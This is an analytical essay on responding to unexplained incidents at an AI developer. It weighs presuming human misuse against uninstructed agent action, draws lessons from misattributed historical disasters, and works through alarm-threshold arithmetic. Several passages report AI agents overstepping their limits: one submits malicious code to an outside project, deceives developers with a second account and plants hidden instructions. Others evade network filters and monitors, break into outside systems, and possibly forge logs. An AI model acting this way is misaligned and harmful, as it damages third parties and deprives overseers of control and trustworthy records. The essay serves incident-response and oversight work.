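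The third premise is roughly right about the developer's own systems, but outside them the evidence is split. A security executive's opinion piece in TechRadar points out that laboratories can see what their agents said and which tools they called, but only the affected organisation can see what those calls did. The piece gives 90 days as a typical retention period for organisations' records and says Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. By then a victim's logs might have been deleted, leaving the developer unable to use them to disprove anything.

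A presumption works best when it runs against the interests of whoever holds the evidence, since that gives them a reason to produce it. Hospitals dislike writing to patients, so they have good reason to do the four-factor assessment properly. A developer may not mind a presumption of misuse, because it treats the company as the victim of a crime. If the developer's control of the evidence is a reason to presume misuse, it is at least as good a reason to presume uninstructed action, which the company could disprove only by opening its agents' transcripts.

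How easily a company can undo a wrong presumption of misuse depends on what it did because of it. It can reissue passwords and unblock an address in minutes, but it can't easily take back an accusation or a public statement that blames a foreign government. If it took the model offline, customers who needed it during that time will already have gone without it.

Together, the premises support acting early and requiring the developer to explain itself, but they don't show that a person caused the failure. The case for presuming misuse is stronger on practical grounds. Security teams already rehearse for intruders, and the police know how to handle a report of theft. A plan that would hinder a clever thief also covers much of what a clever AI agent might do, and nearly everything a broken update might do. If a company has no other plan, presuming misuse is much better than presuming a glitch.

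### Innocent staff and overlooked agents

The obvious objection to presuming misuse is that it blames innocent people. In the invented case, the first would be the engineer who reported the transfer, because she was on shift, had access, and was looking at the network logs at three in the morning. If reporting an oddity makes someone a suspect, the next engineer may decide it was probably a backup and not report it. The health rule partly addresses this by excluding some honest mistakes from the definition of a breach, such as unintentional access by a staff member acting in good faith and within their authority, provided that no improper disclosure follows. An AI company could get much the same protection by cancelling and reissuing everybody's credentials at once, so that the precaution singles out nobody.

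A more serious objection for a frontier developer is that looking for a person means overlooking the AI as the source. Existing guidance already tends to do this. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a presentation on NIST's general guide, lists several roles that AI can play in an incident, but only the role of victim or target fits the guide's working definition.

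A July 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute shows how much this matters. The Institute had given internet access to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent concluded that infecting a stranger's open-source software project would help it complete its task, and it submitted malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed and warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code, argued with him, and opened a second account to vouch for the first.

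Demir mistakenly thought he was arguing with people. He began to doubt himself until he ran the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected it. Demir's mistake did no harm, because rejecting malicious code is right whoever wrote it. TechRadar's columnist similarly advises organisations in that position to treat the event as an intrusion and report it as one.

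Presuming misuse is fairly safe for a victim but much riskier for the agent's operator. The same agent had planted hidden instructions in a second project and sent deceptive emails to two developers. Someone looking for a human attacker would have blocked two accounts and waited for the person behind them to try again. Only the institute running the test could stop the agent, and only if it knew to look there. A rule for frontier developers would bind companies in the operator's position.

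### Sorting by a cause nobody knows yet

Two recent schemes address uninstructed action, but both sort incidents by cause. The October 2026 practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence".) Because an attacker's orders count as instructions, the definition excludes hijacked agents and models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a concealed way of making them misbehave.

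The engineer can see that a control failed and judge whether the failure is significant, but that night she can't check the definition's "uninstructed" condition, which requires reading the agents' transcripts in full. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. She can't yet apply that term either, because she doesn't know whether the event became a control incident.

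The BeyondTrust expert whose article Lebanon24 summarises makes a similar complaint. During an incident, the investigator usually doesn't know an agent's intent, but does have an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The expert advises asking first whose credentials were used and leaving the reason for later. BeyondTrust sells identity security and would be expected to recommend this, but the engineer could follow the advice at three in the morning.

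The response doesn't have to wait for the agencies' definition, because the shutdown triggers in the practices are events anyone can see, such as a monitor outage. The definition should be more useful afterwards, when companies report incidents and officials compare them.

Gruetzemacher's division between accidental and adversarial loss of control is harder to use during an incident. The adversary in that framework is the AI itself, so a human who steals the weights and controls the copy fits neither category. In one type of accident, the combined behaviour of several AI systems resembles an attack although none of them intends one, so responders can't tell from appearances alone whether a failure is accidental or adversarial.

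The engineer can still use parts of Gruetzemacher's framework. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if the breaker is compromised. That reasoning applies well to a dark monitor, though a dark monitor isn't quite the same as a broken circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher also thinks it prudent for every system to restart in a restricted "safe mode" after an incident, whether or not there was an adversary.

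A responder who doesn't know the cause could stop as quickly as for an accident and restart as slowly as for an adversary. The company loses some extra days of service if the cause was an accident, but if it was an adversary, the slow restart avoids a repeat of what happened at OpenAI in July, when agents were back on the internet within a day or so of the tests resuming.

This combination makes sense only for measures inside one company or data centre. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response includes shutting down electricity supplies. The framework generally advises against automatic cut-offs at that level because a false alarm would do so much damage, and it requires extremely confident verification first.

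Japan AISI's proposed framework assesses an incident by observability (how well people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (how well they can contain it), neither of which depends on the cause. The engineer knows that she couldn't see the model or its agents for forty minutes, and that she can stop them now but can't stop a copy running somewhere else.

### When laboratories could not rule out danger

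AI developers have already acted on unresolved doubt, though about what their models could do rather than what had happened to them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" standard, a set of stronger protections against theft of the model's weights and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its policy at the time required stronger protections both for models that had reached a danger threshold and for models it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

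Under that policy, Anthropic had to presume that the model was dangerous unless the company's own tests showed it was safely below the threshold. The tests had cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if further testing cleared the model. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

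A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The protections were the same, but the cases differed in what Anthropic claimed to know, and therefore in what could end the protections.

Both companies presumed that the worst outcome was possible and added safeguards, without presuming that anybody had done anything. Their practice supports acting on a possibility before anyone believes it, but it gives less support to presuming misuse. It is closest to the default that assumes no cause.

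Anthropic's new filters needed moderately more computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but customers could keep using the model. Switching off a model in the middle of the night is a much bigger step to take on the same amount of doubt. Developers can also repeat a capability test next month with better methods, whereas the forty minutes happened only once and the evidence from them gets worse with time.

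The invented company also could not cite protections like these as proof that nobody on its staff took the weights. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), a revision in the same month as the Opus 4 release excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand.

Ruling out a danger has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If that trend continues, a precaution that stays in place until somebody rules out the danger may become permanent.

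In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It also recommends that all frontier developers "make a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, though it says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

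Under the policy, analysts should consider that AI systems able to take over most AI research may have manipulated much of the key evidence. The invented company already has this problem, because if an agent could switch off the monitor, it might also have written the log entry attributing the shutdown to a software update.

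## Cases in which the cause was misjudged at first

Like engineers facing an unexplained AI failure, people investigating poisonings, plane crashes and power cuts have had to work out the cause, and some were wrong for months. A few mistook sabotage for an accident, and others mistook an ordinary breakdown for an attack. Most of these cases are now closed, so we can see the effects of each mistake and what corrected it.

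### Deliberate harm taken for an accident

In September 1984, people who had eaten out in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, began to fall ill with salmonella, a bacterial gut infection. By 10 October there were 751 cases, according to a peer-reviewed account by Török, Tauxe and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1997). Restaurant workers were among the sick, and they were the first to be suspected. *Salmonella Case Study* (2023), a student paper, lists a New York Times article headlined "Ill Handlers Suspected In Oregon Food Poisonings".

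The evidence never fitted that theory very well. Investigators found no food, supplier or water source common to all ten affected restaurants. Eight of the ten had salad bars, compared with three of the town's other 28 restaurants. Sick workers may have spread the infection, but Török and colleagues found no evidence that they had started it.

Health officials considered sabotage and rejected it, partly because nobody had an obvious motive, nobody had claimed responsibility, and they knew of no earlier case like it. These are all sensible reasons to doubt sabotage, but investigators who rule it out for lack of an earlier case will miss the first attack of any new kind.

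The error lasted about a year. The investigation had stalled until September 1985, when Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who led a religious commune in the area, publicly accused several of his former aides of serious crimes, including the poisoning. Investigators then found a salmonella strain in the commune's laboratory that they could not distinguish from the outbreak strain. Commune members had contaminated the salad bars to see whether they could keep voters at home during a county election.

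The mistake probably did little to prolong the outbreak. Restaurants closed their salad bars in late September, before anyone knew the source, and that helped whether an infected cook or a poisoner had contaminated the food, although a determined poisoner could have moved on to something else. The harm came later, because the people responsible stayed free for another year. During that time, some of the commune's leaders plotted to murder a federal prosecutor.

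Sabotage is even easier to miss when the equipment often breaks anyway. Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The Christian Science Monitor reports that, according to international inspectors, the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in mid-November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by 18 February 2010.

The IR-1 centrifuges in use were unreliable. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, note that discussions of the IR-1's troubles had often pointed to mechanical failures or operational problems. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* puts the failure rate at about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, about 220 centrifuges would have failed in the three months between the two inspection reports. A loss of 1,000 is more than four times that,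 which is suspicious, although a bad batch of parts could also break many machines at once.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors, probably caused the breakages. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, and by November researchers had worked out that it targeted motor drives of the kind Natanz used. The public explanation came most of a year after the breakages. Nobody outside Iran knows exactly what the plant's engineers believed in the meantime, so it is partly a guess that they mistook an attack for a fault. The Iran Primer suggests only that Stuxnet may account for much of the sudden spike in breakages.

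The plant directly lost more than a tenth of its centrifuges. If the engineers did blame the hardware, they would also have been installing new centrifuges controlled by infected computers. The number of failures was the clue available to them, but they could have used it only if they knew how many to expect. Similarly, the company with the dark monitor can learn little from one crash unless it has recorded how often the monitor crashes on ordinary nights.

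### Accidents taken for deliberate harm

On 10 November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". A water pump near Springfield had burned out, and the centre had learned that someone had connected to the pump's control system from an internet address in Russia. It concluded that an intruder had switched the system on and off until the pump failed.

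ICS-CERT, the federal team that dealt with attacks on industrial equipment, heard about this six days later and sent people to the site. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, issued on 23 November 2011, states that neither ICS-CERT nor the FBI had found any evidence of an intrusion or of stolen passwords.

The Russian connection came from Jim Mimlitz, who owned the company that had set up the control system. Someone had asked him to check some data while he was on holiday in Russia. Chicagoist's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011) reports that his credentials were plainly linked to the Russian address, but that nobody at the intelligence centre or the state police had contacted him. A news report quoted in Schneier's *Hack Against SCADA System* adds that the connection took place months before the pump failed.

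The error lasted thirteen days, though a phone call could have corrected it within an hour. No customers were affected, but the error led federal investigators to inspect a worn-out pump, and it cast suspicion on Mimlitz's company after somebody leaked the report to the press. Joe Weiss, a security specialist quoted in the same news report, was shocked that the centre had released its claims without corroborating them.

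ICS-CERT ruled out an attack while it was still analyzing the pump. Similarly, the engineer may be able to establish that nobody stole the weights well before she learns why the monitor crashed, and she need not delay decisions about the precautions against theft until she knows the cause of the crash.

The crash of TWA Flight 800 took much longer to explain. On 17 July 1996, the Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island about twelve minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Many witnesses saw a fireball. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), about a third of them described a streak of light rising towards it, which sounds very much like a missile.

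It was reasonable to suspect a crime when TWA Flight 800 crashed. In a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), Senator Strom Thurmond recalled the bombings in New York in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. At the time of the crash, a man was on trial for conspiring to destroy American airliners. Most of the wreckage lay under 100 feet of water, so investigators could not check the aircraft for signs of a bomb.

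Michael Marx, a former metallurgist at the NTSB, told senators that by about September to November 1996 his colleagues had most of the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 in a hangar and saw no damage from a bomb or missile. He thought it was unreasonable to keep pushing those theories after that. The FBI continued its criminal inquiry for another year and closed it in November 1997, having found no evidence of a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997). By then it had traced every piece of cargo to its origin and checked every worker who had touched the plane, at a cost of $14 million to $20 million, according to The Spokesman-Review.

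The FBI's handling of one report probably did more harm than the financial cost. In January 1997, fire investigators at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) concluded that a mechanical failure in the centre fuel tank was the likely cause. According to *FBI* (1999), by Congress's auditors at GAO, James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's New York office, at first refused to accept the ATF report. He then took it reluctantly and told ATF that he did not want it to go to the NTSB. The NTSB obtained an unofficial copy but could not refer to it in public, so it could not use the report to press the aviation regulator for faster action on the fuel tanks of other 747s.

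In notes from the time, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*, an ATF manager accused the FBI of "risking hundreds of lives" because a hundred planes had the same wiring. Kallstrom insisted that he forwarded the report within days, according to a senator in the Congressional Record (1999). FBI officials told the auditors that an administrative error might have stopped it from arriving. No other 747 blew up in this way while the agencies argued, but other passengers were at risk without knowing it.

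Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, suggested a motive beyond stubbornness. He said the FBI feared that if the case came to trial, the defence would be entitled to see the ATF report and could use it to help clear a suspect. Evidence of a fault gives safety investigators a reason to inspect similar aircraft immediately, but it can also help the defence in a criminal trial.

The FBI also had a more defensible reason for withholding information. US air accident investigations include outside parties, including companies with a stake in the result, and the FBI worried about showing them sensitive material. An AI developer that suspects theft would have a similar worry about sharing logs. But the FBI decided what the NTSB learned and when, and the material it withheld included a report in which the CIA concluded that no missile had hit the plane.

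The NTSB adopted its final report on TWA Flight 800 in August 2000, four years after the crash. It concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded. It could not be certain what had ignited the vapour, but considered a short circuit the most likely source. It attributed the streak of light witnesses had seen to fuel burning from the aircraft after the explosion. The investigators were much more confident that the crash was not an attack than they ever were about the exact fault.

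A similar suspicion did much less harm in Spain. Just after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, the electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Spain lost 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, about 60 per cent of what the country was using. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, declined to rule out any hypothesis that afternoon. The next day, the grid operator Red Eléctrica provisionally ruled out a cyberattack.

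That same day, a judge at Spain's national criminal court opened an inquiry into possible terrorism. His order (Audiencia Nacional, 2025) described the cause as unknown and cyberterrorism as one possibility among several. The judge argued that power grids attract terrorists, and cited attacks on Ukrainian electricity companies in 2016 that he believed had left millions of people without power. He considerably overstated the damage, since the best-documented attack there, in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers.

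He asked Red Eléctrica, the police and a government cybersecurity centre for at least preliminary reports within ten days. Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reports that he closed the case on 12 January 2026, after more than eight months, without finding even minimal signs of terrorist sabotage. The dismissal was provisional, according to Ara's *Causes of the power outage*.

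In March 2026 a European panel of 49 experts reported that many factors had combined to cause the blackout, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that disconnected one after another (ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, 2026). The panel took nearly eleven months to reach this conclusion, but Spain did not have to wait for it, or for the judge, to restore power, and some supply was back by half past four on the first afternoon.

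The judge in Madrid remained suspicious for about half as long as the FBI did. His suspicion seems to have done little harm, because he asked the technical bodies for their findings and did not take charge of the evidence. A company that suspects theft could follow this example by giving the police and the engineers their own copies of the same logs.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Somebody had accidentally fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers ended the alarm within minutes, after checking data from the satellites and radars that would have detected a real launch and finding nothing.

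On 3 June 1980, displays at the command that controlled America's nuclear bombers showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the warning sensors had detected nothing, and the displays at different command posts did not match. The false warnings recurred three days later.

Engineers traced both alarms to a failed chip in a communications device. The device constantly sent messages to show that the line was working, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. The chip had begun replacing some zeros with twos. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the alarms in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980, and the General Accounting Office examined the warning system's failures the following year.

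Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he admitted that he had been far from certain, but said that he did not trust the new system and thought a real first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles. Ground radars then detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Much of this account comes from Petrov himself, so some details may be unreliable.

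For all of these alarms, the best check was a second source of information that the original error could not have affected. For example, a bad chip in a communications device doesn't change radar readings. The engineer can use the network log for a similar check, though the storage provider's records would be better.

Petrov's other argument, that nobody would start a war with five missiles, is more doubtful as a general method because it depends on guessing what a sensible attacker would do. Petrov was right, but the health officials in Oregon reasoned similarly when they could not see why anyone would poison a salad bar, and they were wrong.

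These alarms make a strong case against launching a nuclear strike on doubtful evidence, because nobody can recall a missile, and a strike would have killed millions of people and almost certainly brought another in return. They are a poor guide to switching off a computer system, though people sometimes treat them as a general warning against acting too soon. A company that pauses its biology model by mistake can start it again in the morning, with some disruption to its customers.

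The commanders started engines and put aircraft in the air before they knew whether the warning was real, because they could undo these steps and might not have had time for them later. These steps still carried risk, since an opponent who saw bombers getting ready could have become alarmed too. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. An AI company that abruptly cuts off a foreign government's access might also cause alarm, even if it can restore the access later.

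### Which mistakes were cheap

An engineer cannot use these cases to estimate how likely an attack is. People remember them because somebody was badly wrong, and they rarely write about a worn-out pump that everyone diagnosed correctly. The record is also biased against hidden attacks. Investigators tend to look into an accident mistaken for sabotage and eventually clear it up, but sabotage mistaken for an accident may stay in the files as an accident for good. If Rajneesh had kept quiet, the outbreak in The Dalles might still be blamed on poor kitchen hygiene. The number of cases on each side therefore does not give an error rate, and any choice between risking false alarms and risking missed attacks has to rest on other evidence.

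The cases are more useful for comparing what people did while they were wrong. Closing the salad bars worked under either theory, and restaurants could reopen them. Bomber crews who had started their engines could turn them off. The Spanish grid operator restored power much as it would have after an attack, though after a real attack it would also have had to make sure the intruder was gone. These measures were worthwhile even without the right explanation, and people suffered little from the mistake.

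Other kinds of mistake did more harm. In Illinois, officials made a written accusation before anyone had phoned the man whose login had been used. In New York, the FBI kept a safety finding from the people who could have acted on it. At Natanz, if the usual account is right, engineers replaced what had broken and carried on. Carrying on leaves an attacker in place, though it can look cautious because it involves no drastic step.

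None of these cases involved a machine that acted on its own initiative. Investigators had to decide between a human culprit and an accident, and they could usually do so by ruling one out. With agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, ruling out an accident still leaves open whether a person ordered the agents to act.

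## Weighing false alarms against delay

The engineer can't tell from past cases how likely an attack is, but she can compare the two mistakes she could make. A *false alarm* would be an emergency response to a harmless event, such as taking the biology model offline because of what turns out to be a backup. A *missed alarm* would be leaving the model running and learning too late that the danger was real. How suspicious she should be before she switches the model off depends largely on how much harm each mistake would do.

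### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of taking the model offline needlessly, L the loss from leaving it running when the danger is real, and p the probability that the danger is real. If she acts, she wastes C whenever there was no danger, so on average she loses (1 − p) × C. If she does nothing, she loses p × L on average. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

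p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that C is $20 million, mostly in lost business, and L is $10 billion. The threshold is then 20 divided by 10,020, or about 0.2 per cent, so she should take the model offline if she thinks there is more than about one chance in 500 that the danger is real. She could be right to do this even if she is 99 per cent sure that she is looking at a backup.

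The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from delay. If the two harms were equal, as they might be when deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If a thief already has the weights, taking the model offline would prevent almost no loss, so even certainty about the theft wouldn't justify it. The engineer therefore needs a separate threshold for each measure.

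### How rare dangers make most alarms false

The engineer also needs an estimate of p. People who rely on an alarm tend to get this wrong because they consider the alarm's accuracy but forget the *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind are dangerous.

Suppose the company has a detector that flags 90 per cent of dangerous events and 1 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform on a million events at two base rates of dangerous events.

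| | 1 event in 10,000 is dangerous | 1 event in a million is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events | 100 | 1 |
| Dangerous events that set off the alarm | 90 | 0.9 on average |
| Harmless events that set off the alarm | 9,999 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 0.9% | about 0.009% |
| Average loss prevented by acting on an alarm | about $89 million | about $0.9 million |

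At the higher base rate, more than 99 per cent of alarms are false, but acting on them is still worthwhile because the 0.9 per cent chance that an alarm is real is well above the 0.2 per cent threshold. At the lower base rate, the company would spend $20 million to prevent an average loss of less than $1 million. Acting is worthwhile only if the base rate is above about one in 45,000.

Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. At the lower base rate, even if it caught every dangerous event, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 0.009 to 0.01 per cent. To make acting on an alarm worthwhile, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless events to about one in 2,200.

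Real base rates are hard to estimate because they depend on what people count. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. The company found them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and describes a search of 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million.

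The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models behaved no better. Neither is a base rate for mass casualties, since none of the four incidents came close to causing them. The engineer probably has no record of nights like hers, so her base rate will be partly a guess.

### Waiting as a third option

Besides acting or doing nothing, the engineer can investigate first. Suppose six hours of investigation would identify the cause, and the alarm has a 0.9 per cent chance of being real. If the cause is harmless, waiting saves her the $20 million. If the danger is real, she acts six hours late and loses part of what she could have saved.

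If the delay forfeits 10 per cent of L, or $1 billion, a 0.9 per cent chance of losing it costs about $9 million on average. Waiting would save her about $20 million, so she should wait. If the delay forfeits 30 per cent of L, the average cost rises to about $27 million, and she should take the model offline before investigating. The two options break even when the delay forfeits about 22 per cent of L.

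The engineer therefore has to judge how much worse things could get by nine in the morning, which depends on the explanation. Waiting until then loses very little if a thief has already finished, but it could lose nearly everything if an agent is still moving through the company's computers.

The calculation also assumes that the inquiry will work. If six hours gives only an even chance of finding the cause, the expected saving halves to about $10 million, and waiting is barely worthwhile even when it forfeits only 10 per cent of L. If the inquiry depends on a storage provider that doesn't answer the phone at night, waiting may not be worthwhile.

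The inquiry can continue after the model is taken offline, and the $20 million can represent the cost of six hours offline during that inquiry. At the same hourly rate, three weeks offline would cost about $1.7 billion and raise the threshold from 0.2 to about 14 per cent, so a suspicion strong enough to justify taking the model offline overnight may be far too weak to justify keeping it offline for a month.

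Companies can also lose time after deciding to act. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the training run went on for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company that plans to investigate for an hour should therefore add to that hour the time it would need to stop the system if the automatic controls failed.

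### Gathering evidence in steps

The engineer can check one thing, see how much it changes her estimate, and then decide whether to check another, rather than commit to a six-hour inquiry in advance. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on military problems in the United States during the Second World War, developed the theory of this method, called sequential testing.

Wald's typical problem was how to inspect a batch of goods, such as shells. The usual approach was to test a fixed number and then decide. Under Wald's method, the inspector tests one item at a time, and after each test compares how likely the results so far would be from a good batch and from a bad one. The inspector rejects the batch if the results are much more likely from a bad batch, accepts it if they are much more likely from a good one, and otherwise keeps testing.

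The limits depend on which errors the inspector can tolerate. An inspector willing to reject 1 per cent of good batches and accept 10 per cent of bad ones should reject a batch once the results are about 90 times as likely with a bad batch as with a good one, and accept it once they are about ten times as likely with a good batch as with a bad one. For the same error rates, this method often needs about half as many tests on average as the fixed approach, because the results for most batches become clear early.

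Using this method, the engineer could start with a 0.9 per cent chance of danger, or odds of 111 to 1 against. She would take the model offline if the chance rose above 2 per cent, which is about where it stops being worthwhile to wait longer if waiting forfeits 10 per cent of L. She would drop the matter if the chance fell below 0.05 per cent.

She first finds that the monitor crashed during a scheduled update. She judges this four times as likely if nothing is wrong as if the danger is real, so the odds against danger rise to 444 to 1 and the chance of danger falls to about 0.2 per cent. That is between her limits, so she keeps looking. If she next finds an invoice from a new storage provider, and judges it five times as likely if nothing is wrong, the odds against danger rise to 2,220 to 1 and she can stop looking. If she instead finds that somebody logged in from an unknown computer just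 before the gap, and judges that ten times as likely if the danger is real, the odds against danger fall to 44 to 1. The chance of danger is then above 2 per cent, so she takes the model offline.

Her position is harder than the inspector's because an AI failure can get worse while she waits, whereas a batch of shells doesn't. She therefore also needs a deadline for acting, even if the evidence is still between her limits. She can multiply the odds in this way only if each check is independent of the others. If the same intruder or agent could have forged both the update log and the invoice, the two together are little better evidence than one alone.

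Anthropic's larger search shows how checking in stages saves effort, though it had only two fixed stages. Reading all 481 million transcripts carefully would have been too expensive. Instead, a cheap first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, to one of the company's Claude models for closer reading.

The weakness is that nobody rechecks what the early stage leaves out. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company did not discover that incident until August (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The larger search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search that catches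 only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

### What repeated false alarms do to people

If false alarms lead people to stop taking alarms seriously, each one does harm beyond the $20 million it costs. A company whose alarms are real 0.9 per cent of the time would have about 110 false alarms for every real one, and its staff might have stopped hurrying by the time the real one came.

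The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, such as strength. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher.

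These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. People in areas with many false warnings may also differ from people elsewhere in ways the analysis did not account for.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the forecaster Spann, who had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year. But that is roughly the national average, so the figure alone doesn't show that Birmingham's residents had more reason than other Americans to ignore a warning.

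Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), usually within a month of one of 17 weather events, and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false warnings were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But those people did not think that false warnings were more common where they lived, so it is unclear how the warnings could have made them complacent. Only 11 per cent of the households sampled took part. The researchers also measured false warnings by county, so the study compares only 17 places, and one or two unusual counties could affect the result substantially.

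In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,100 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it. But false warnings were so common in the region that counties differed less, which limited the comparison. About 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false.

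The surveys relied on what people remembered doing and could not include anyone killed by a tornado. The tornado research makes a cry-wolf effect plausible but leaves its size very uncertain.

Hospital staff often hear false alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alerts for 461 patients, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled irregular heart rhythms and found that about 89 per cent were false.

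Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital to see how such alarms affected them. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action. This is closer to direct evidence of alarm fatigue, but nurses who had heard many alarms may also have been busier. They may also have learned that a particular patient's monitor was unreliable, in which case responding to it slowly could be good judgement.

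The engineer can add this effect to her calculation. Responding to 111 false alarms costs the company about $2.2 billion, and responding to the one real alarm saves $10 billion. If the false alarms made staff slow enough to lose 10 per cent of that saving, the extra cost would be $1 billion, or about $9 million for each false alarm. C would rise from $20 million to $29 million, and the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.3 per cent. The company would do better to ignore its alarms only if inattention wasted more than three-quarters of the saving. The tornado studies don't suggest a loss that large, but they concern people who hear a few warnings a year, while the nurses hear hundreds a day.

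An AI company can also limit the damage from a false alarm by telling its staff the next morning what set it off and why pausing the model was still reasonable. Forecasters lack this remedy. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. The company can also automate first steps such as blocking an address, since repeated alarms don't make software less likely to act.

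### Tens of thousands of events under investigation

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September 2026 Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which frontier models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Among other things, the models had escaped from closed test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get past monitors. Some of these events happened in tests and others in the real world.

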